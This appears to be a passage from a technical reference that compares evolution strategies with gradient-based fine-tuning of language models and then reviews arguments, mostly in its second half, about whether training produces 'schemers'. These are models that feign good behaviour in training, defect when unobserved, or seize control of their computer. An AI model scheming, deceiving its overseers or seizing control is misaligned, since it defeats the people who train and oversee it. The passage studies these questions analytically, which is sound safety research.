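The formula may explain why the length of training matters. Since α is half of σ in these experiments, the random walk changes a typical weight by (σ/2)·√(T/N) after T steps with N copies. With 30 copies, this change reaches σ after 120 steps, so the model is then about as far from its starting point as a noisy copy is from the model. After four stages of 300 steps, the drift is about 3σ.

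Abdi and colleagues observed the same kind of decline within one task. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown with ES, it had almost stopped improving at the task after about 200 steps. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, kept falling and ended about 10% below its peak. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. Abdi and colleagues attribute the decline to the size and density of the ES changes, which were about 1,000 times as large as GRPO's after 500 steps. The timing fits a random walk that continues after learning has stopped, although they tested only one older ability.

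Liang and colleagues found that even the reward on the training task can rise, peak and then decline under constant settings, with both ES and GRPO. They explain this with a model in which the reward curves steeply along a few directions in weight space and slightly along many. The weights soon settle in the steep directions, which provide most of the gain. Noise builds up slowly in the slightly curved directions until it lowers the reward more than further training raises it. They recommend stopping early or reducing the noise over time.

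Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, had reported that ES preserved the original model's behavior better than GRPO did. They trained a model to give short answers, then used KL divergence to measure how far its outputs on similar questions had moved from the original model's. At nearly equal rewards, the divergence was 0.81 with ES and 1.59 with GRPO. Some GRPO runs with little or no penalty on divergence also produced short strings of meaningless symbols, which earned a high reward. ES did not do this, perhaps because it optimizes the average reward over nearby weight settings, and a trick that works only at one precise setting adds little to that average.

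These findings are compatible, because Qiu and colleagues measured outputs on the task they had trained on. On Countdown alone, Hoy and colleagues also found less divergence with ES than with GRPO (0.21 versus 0.38). The extra changes under ES appeared mainly on other tasks.

Large weight changes may not always cause forgetting, however. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (August 2026) reports that all the gains from ES come from the small share of weights with larger changes, and that tests of other abilities do not necessarily show catastrophic forgetting. It also reports that GRPO is stronger when a model gets one attempt at a question, while ES gains more when one success in several attempts is enough. If so, the two methods produce models that differ in their answers as well as their weights.

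### Why 30 copies can be enough

If each ES step is almost at a right angle to the slope, it may seem strange that ES learns at all. But movement at a right angle does harm only if the reward curves downwards in that direction. Let g be the steepness of the reward and S the sum of its downward curvatures over all directions. If chance plays no part in the scores and the curvature along the slope itself is small, one step changes the reward on average by about

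αg − α²S/(2N).

The first term is the gain from moving up the slope, and the second is the loss caused by the noise. ES makes progress if N is greater than αS/(2g), and the number of weights does not appear in this condition. If all 4 billion directions were equally curved, S would be 40 million times as large as if only 100 had that curvature and the rest were flat. A task that needs 30 copies with 100 curved directions would need 1.2 billion copies if all the directions were curved.

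Liang and colleagues propose that the fine-tuning landscape has few curved directions, and that their number doesn't grow in proportion to the model's size. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had already found that fine-tuning can work just as well when restricted to a few dimensions.

To test the idea, Liang and colleagues made 240 noisy copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models, which had 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights. They calculated how much the best of N copies improved on the original as N increased. On three tasks, the improvement rose quickly, then levelled off at around 30 to 40 copies, whatever the size of the model.

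The levelling off is weak evidence by itself because, as Liang and colleagues accept, some flattening is expected anyway. Even on a straight slope, in any number of dimensions, the best of 30 copies is expected to be 2.0 standard deviations above average and the best of 60 only 2.3. Two other results are more informative. The larger models did not need more copies, and with small enough noise, the best of 30 was still an improvement at every model size. If the total curvature had grown in proportion to the number of weights, noise of the same size should have done far more damage in the largest model. But Liang and colleagues inferred the low curvature from these effects and did not measure it directly.

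### Guessing near a pretrained model

The success of random guessing in *Neural Thickets* shows that some improvements are very close to the original weights. If the reward has a constant slope, the best of 3,000 random guesses is expected to lie about 3.5σ up the slope. With the settings used by Hoy and colleagues, ES also scores 3,000 copies in 100 steps, but it can move up to 50σ in that direction because each step starts from the result of the last. Guessing can therefore compete with ES only if useful changes lie very near the starting point.

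Gan and Isola measured how often random changes to a model's weights improve it. They added noise to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights and counted the copies that beat the original by a given margin. The share of such copies rose steadily with the size of the model. Most of these copies were specialists. When Gan and Isola tested 500 copies on seven tasks, those that did best on one task often did worse on others.

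The full method relies heavily on the vote among the 50 best copies, as the single best copy did much less well on its own. Voting over 50 answers also helped the other methods, bringing a 7-billion-weight model trained with PPO, GRPO or ES to about 79% on Countdown. Gan and Isola found that training a single model on the 50 copies' answers keeps most of the benefit of voting, but this step uses gradients.

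Some of the gains were also superficial. On a set of school mathematics problems, guessing and voting raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-weight model by about 31 percentage points. About 19 points came from questions the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and about 12 from questions it had got wrong. Format also accounted for a large part of GRPO's gains, so the tie between the methods partly reflects how easy it is to learn a format.

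The method fails without good pretraining. When it started from untrained weights, its accuracy was close to zero at every model size. It did not improve GPT-2, which has 0.1 billion weights, and it only slightly improved a model with 0.5 billion. The gains became large at around 1.5 billion weights.

A much smaller experiment separates the effect of pretraining from that of model size. Gan and Isola trained a simple network to continue several kinds of curves, including waves and straight lines, then added noise to its weights. Some of the noisy copies continued a given straight line much better than the original network did. When the starting network was untrained, none of the noisy copies did well. A network trained only on straight lines was already almost perfect, so noise could not improve it.

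Gan and Isola conclude that once a model has a strong enough pretrained representation, it matters little whether gradients, evolution or guessing adapts it. The evidence mostly supports this for accuracy on the tasks they tested. They leave open whether guessing could add abilities far beyond those of the original model, and the gains from guessing were levelling off as they increased the number of guesses.

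## Arguments about AI goals that treat training as a random draw or as evolution

Some writers on AI safety compare training to a random draw or to biological evolution to predict which goals a trained AI system will have. Counting possible goals gives the wrong odds even for a random draw of weights. Counting the weight settings that produce each goal gives the right odds for such a draw, but those odds apply to SGD only under conditions that nobody has checked for goals. The evolution argument makes it plausible that training can produce a model with aims of its own, but it gives little idea of how often this happens.

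### The counting argument

In this debate, a schemer is a model that behaves well in training only because this helps it pursue some other goal later. Xu (2020), in *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*, argues that training will probably produce one:

1. With enough training, a powerful model ends up pursuing the training objective.
2. A well-meaning model does this because the objective is its own final goal, or because it aims at whatever it understands the objective to be. A schemer does it as a means to a different goal.
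3. Very few goals make a model well-meaning, but a great many make scheming useful.
4. So a random model that pursues the objective is probably a schemer.
5. We should therefore expect SGD to produce a schemer, unless SGD systematically favours well-meaning models.

Xu illustrates the third step with an analogy from Buck Shlegeris. In it, only Jesus shares God's values exactly, and few people reliably follow the Bible as Martin Luther did, but anyone who hopes to reach heaven can be like Blaise Pascal.

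Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* separates a strict version of the counting argument from a hazy one. In the strict version, more schemers than non-schemers would earn high reward in training, so SGD should select a schemer. Carlsmith points out that this assumes SGD is equally likely to select any high-reward model, which he doubts. SGD may be more likely to produce some of these models than others, just as Bob may eat Mexican food because he likes it better, even in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one.

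In the hazy version of the argument, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. Carlsmith finds this version more persuasive, but calls it "unprincipled and informal". The argument doesn't require SGD to resemble a random draw, but it gives no definite probability, and good evidence about SGD's biases would override it.

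### Goals, functions and weights

The fourth step depends on what we count. Imagine a model with 12 weights, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, so there are 4,096 possible settings. Suppose the model is well-meaning if its first five weights match a certain pattern, whatever the other seven are. It is a schemer if its first eight weights match a different pattern, and the last four determine its ultimate goal. Only these two kinds of setting fit the training data.

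All of these models behave perfectly in training. They behave differently only in one new situation, where a model could seize control of its computer unnoticed. Every schemer seizes control, whatever its ultimate goal, and no well-meaning model does.

| What we count | Well-meaning | Schemer |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | 1 | 16 |
| Functions | 1 | 1 |
| Weight settings | 128 | 16 |

Schemers outnumber well-meaning models 16 to 1 if we count goals, the two are tied if we count functions, and well-meaning models outnumber schemers 8 to 1 if we count weight settings. Guess and check draws weight settings at random, so it returns a well-meaning model with probability 128/144, or about 89%.

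Adding ten more weights that help specify a schemer's goal raises the number of scheming goals from 16 to 16,384. But the odds stay at 8 to 1 against scheming, because a well-meaning model can have any values for those ten weights too. The odds depend only on how many weights must be right for each kind of model. If scheming required three particular weights instead of eight, schemers would have 512 settings, even without the ten extra weights, and the odds would be 4 to 1 in their favour.

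*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, makes a similar point using Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if we pick two random endpoints, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick a random midpoint. The post concludes that "random" has no clear meaning until we specify how the draw works.

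A reader replied by proposing that all the weights of an enormous network be chosen at random. Some of the resulting networks would be superintelligent, the reader argued, but only a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly. The author answered that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs readily. The reader's count is meaningful because the proposal specifies how the networks are drawn, but that procedure is guess and check, not SGD.

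### The overfitting objection

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) applies the same reasoning to overfitting, using a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit the training data. Almost all of them get nearly every problem outside the training data wrong. If SGD chose among these functions at random, the network would fail on new problems, but it generalises.

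Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't assume SGD is likely to find whichever kind of model is most numerous, and they put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares counting arguments to the creationist claim that working proteins are too rare for evolution to have found them. Their rarity would matter if evolution drew proteins at random, but it doesn't.

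The overfitting objection works against counting functions or goals, but not against counting weight settings. In the earlier network with two inputs, two functions fitted the data, but 49 of the 51 weight settings produced the same one. A count weighted by volume can therefore predict good generalisation where a count of functions can't.

Evan Hubinger made this reply in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay. He imagines a random string of bits that specifies a model, where each bit that must have a particular value halves the probability. Suppose the simplest well-meaning goal requires *a* particular bits. A schemer requires *l* bits that make it pursue some long-term goal, and the bits after them can specify almost any such goal. A well-meaning model then has a probability of about 2^(−*a*) and a schemer about 2^(−*l*), so schemers are more likely if *l* is smaller than *a*. In the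 12-weight example, *a* is 5 and *l* is 8.

More recently, Steven Byrnes illustrated the same idea with a verbal example. "The goal is" is a shorter string than "The goal is helpfulness", and any random bits that follow it become the goal. Byrnes concludes that the counting and simplicity arguments are two forms of the same argument.

This fixes the logic, but the conclusion now depends on whether *l* is smaller than *a*, which nobody has measured. The argument also assumes that a network has a separate place for its goal, and that almost any content there would work. Belrose and Pope doubt this, because networks that learn a task as a whole usually do better than ones built from interchangeable parts. One of them also replied that there is no reason to expect arguments about random programs to apply to neural networks. Hubinger would be happy to count over a real network's weights, but accepts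 that we don't understand the weights well enough to do it.

### How much simplicity could matter

Since many different goals can lead to scheming, SGD could make a schemer with a very simple goal. Carlsmith considers whether a preference for simplicity would therefore favour schemers, and estimates that the advantage is tiny. A schemer still has to understand the training objective to pretend to pursue it, so a simpler goal only reduces what the model needs to mark one concept as its goal. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts (about 10¹⁵), 50 bits can identify any one of them. At one weight per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion weights.

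Saving 50 weights frees a negligible amount of capacity. But if each fixed bit halves the volume, the same 50 bits multiply the odds by about 10¹⁵. So the estimate is reassuring only if SGD favours simplicity because simpler solutions free weights for other uses. If SGD instead draws solutions in proportion to their volume, the advantage of simpler solutions could be overwhelming.

A schemer may also need extra machinery to work out when to behave and when to defect. Carlsmith notes that this could take additional weights, and anything over 50 bits would cancel the whole advantage. The result of a volume-weighted count could therefore depend on a few dozen bits. Scherlis and Belrose's method estimated the local volume of one small language model as 1 divided by a number with 360 million digits, with an unknown error. A difference of 50 bits would change that number's length by only about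 15 digits.

### What must hold for a volume-weighted count to apply to SGD

Even if someone proved that well-meaning models fill only a tiny fraction of the parameter volume that earns high reward, the result, like the theorems about guess and check, would apply to SGD only with a limit on how much more often SGD finds such models than sampling from the posterior does. SGD's agreement with the posterior has been measured only for common functions on small tasks, so those measurements can't establish that limit.

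Carlsmith gives an example of how SGD might overcome very long odds. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent can halve the number of goals that remain. A hundred steps, very few in a large training run, could then make up the difference, but only if they favour non-schemers. A step that rules out poor performers of both kinds in equal proportion leaves the odds unchanged. Carlsmith suggests that SGD might favour non-schemers because a schemer's extra reasoning slows it down.

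The count must also use the right prior, because developers start from pretrained weights when they train language models to be useful. Gan and Isola found that good solutions can be far more common near such weights than among random networks. So the share of schemers near a pretrained model may be very different from their share among all possible networks.

Evidence about SGD's own biases could make the count unnecessary, but existing theory is hard to apply to goals. Belrose and Pope argue that networks prefer functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. But any competent language model must also do this when someone adds "not" to an instruction. In a 2022 review of research on inductive biases, Pope warned that it is easy to rank functions by how fast they vary, but not by how much they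 incline a network "towards liking geese".

Hubinger cites an experiment in which researchers trained language models to deceive. Later safety training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. This is evidence that SGD may fail to remove such reasoning, but it doesn't show that SGD would produce it in models that weren't trained to deceive.

### Arguments about the path of training

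Xu also makes an argument that doesn't treat SGD as a random draw. Once a model's goal agrees with the training objective in 99% of cases, correcting it further brings little improvement, so the goal changes slowly. Meanwhile, the model keeps learning about the world, including how its own training works. It may therefore become able to scheme before its goal is right, and from then on its good behaviour removes the pressure to correct the goal.

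Xu illustrates this with hand-chosen learning curves, in which scheming becomes possible at step 125, long before the model's goal is right. The result depends on the assumed learning speeds. The optimiser can also affect the order in which networks learn, as in the experiments where SGD learned features one by one and Muon learned them together. Xu also considers the objection that a model which cares only about the current training episode would gain nothing by scheming, but thinks caring about the future is a natural way for goals to generalise.

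Carlsmith considers two other routes to scheming. A model might happen to acquire a goal that extends beyond the current episode, then start scheming once it understands its situation. Or SGD might turn a model with an imperfect goal into the nearest high-reward model, which could be a schemer. Many different goals would lead a model to scheme, so a model with one of them may well be close.

SGD can only change a model in small steps, which is a problem for the nearest-model route to scheming. Suppose a model wants to collect gold coins in the current episode. Removing the time limit from this goal might create a schemer, but SGD will remove it only if small changes in that direction already raise the reward. Gradient descent fails on large parity problems for a similar reason, since a partly correct rule does no better than chance. Carlsmith doesn't rule out a gradual route to scheming,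 but adds that earlier training may have left the model closer to the intended goal than to any scheming one.

These arguments rest on claims about SGD itself, so they don't depend on whether a result about a simpler learner also applies to SGD. The number of scheming goals still matters, but only because it affects how likely one is to be nearby.

### The evolution argument

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives a version of the evolution argument. Natural selection "optimised" humans to leave more offspring, but humans pursue pleasure, love and curiosity. These aims once led to more offspring, but now people use contraception. Similarly, a model could learn an objective that agrees with the training loss only on the training data. The argument covers any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including one that predicts the next word.

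Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a stronger conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Hanson's (2025) summary in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, they argue that it would have been very hard to predict from natural selection that humans would like ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception, and that by analogy we can't predict what today's AI systems will want once they are far more powerful. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book relies on an extended metaphor and offers no theory that data could refute. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about this dispute, one character likewise asks for research on SGD's biases instead of a comparison with another field.

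Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the analogy between evolution and training fails because evolution selects genes that build a brain, which then learns for a lifetime, while SGD adjusts a network's weights directly. At two updates a second over a 20-year generation, the brain makes more than a billion updates for each step of evolution. Pope also points out that modern humans learned their values in the modern environment, not the ancestral one, so they are more like a new network trained on different data than like a trained network that meets unfamiliar inputs.

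Carlsmith adds that humans had no concept of genetic fitness for most of their history, so evolution could not have made it their goal. A language model may already have a concept of its training objective, and SGD could make that objective its goal.

| Feature of evolution that the inference uses | Does SGD share it? |
|---|---|
| It selects for results, whatever the motive | Yes, apart from penalties on the weights |
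| It responds only to situations that actually occur | Yes |
| It builds on what already exists | Yes, though it follows slopes instead of selecting among variants |
| It shapes a learner's values only indirectly, through genes | No, it changes the weights themselves |
| The learner has no concept of the objective | Often not, in the case of language models |
| Each generation learns afresh in a changed environment | No, if the weights stay fixed after training |

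The features that SGD shares with evolution are enough to show that a model could do well in training and still pursue something else. But the first example in this reference shows this without evolution, since every pair of weights with a + b = 2 fitted the training data, whatever it predicted elsewhere. The example of humans would be more useful as evidence of how often such failures happen and how large they are, but evolution has features that SGD lacks, and these could strongly affect both.

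The mathematical links between evolution and gradient descent don't fill this gap. Whitelam and colleagues' result applies to small mutations of a network's weights, not to genes that build a learning brain. Feldman's theorem doesn't determine which of several equally good solutions evolution finds.

Pope uses the same two-level structure to reject the prediction that AI abilities will suddenly grow beyond our control. Pope argues that human abilities grew suddenly because culture let each generation keep some of what earlier ones had learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. Pope sees no comparable waste of learning in AI training, and so no reason to expect a similar jump.

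Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, replies that understanding one historical case doesn't make it useless as evidence, since otherwise we would have to discard most arguments from comparable cases. Pope answers that two cases can look alike and have different causes. If a carmaker's cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, the explosions aren't evidence about other carmakers' cars. Mowshowitz is right that knowing a case's mechanism doesn't make it irrelevant, but we still need a reason to think SGD shares the part of the mechanism that caused the outcome.

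Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, instead rejects the premise, arguing that humans are a great success when measured by reproduction. This is a good reply to the claim that evolution failed completely, but a species can leave many descendants without its members pursuing that as a goal, and the argument from evolution is about what those members do when their circumstances change.

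Experiments on trained networks are more direct evidence than evolution. A later comment on Belrose and Pope's essay describes one in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to go right instead, so gradient training can produce the wrong goal. But placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem, even though a vast number of wrong goals must still have fitted the data. Byrnes replies that this agent was far too simple to scheme. For a model that can scheme, almost any goal is compatible with perfect behaviour in training, so more varied examples might not reveal the wrong one.
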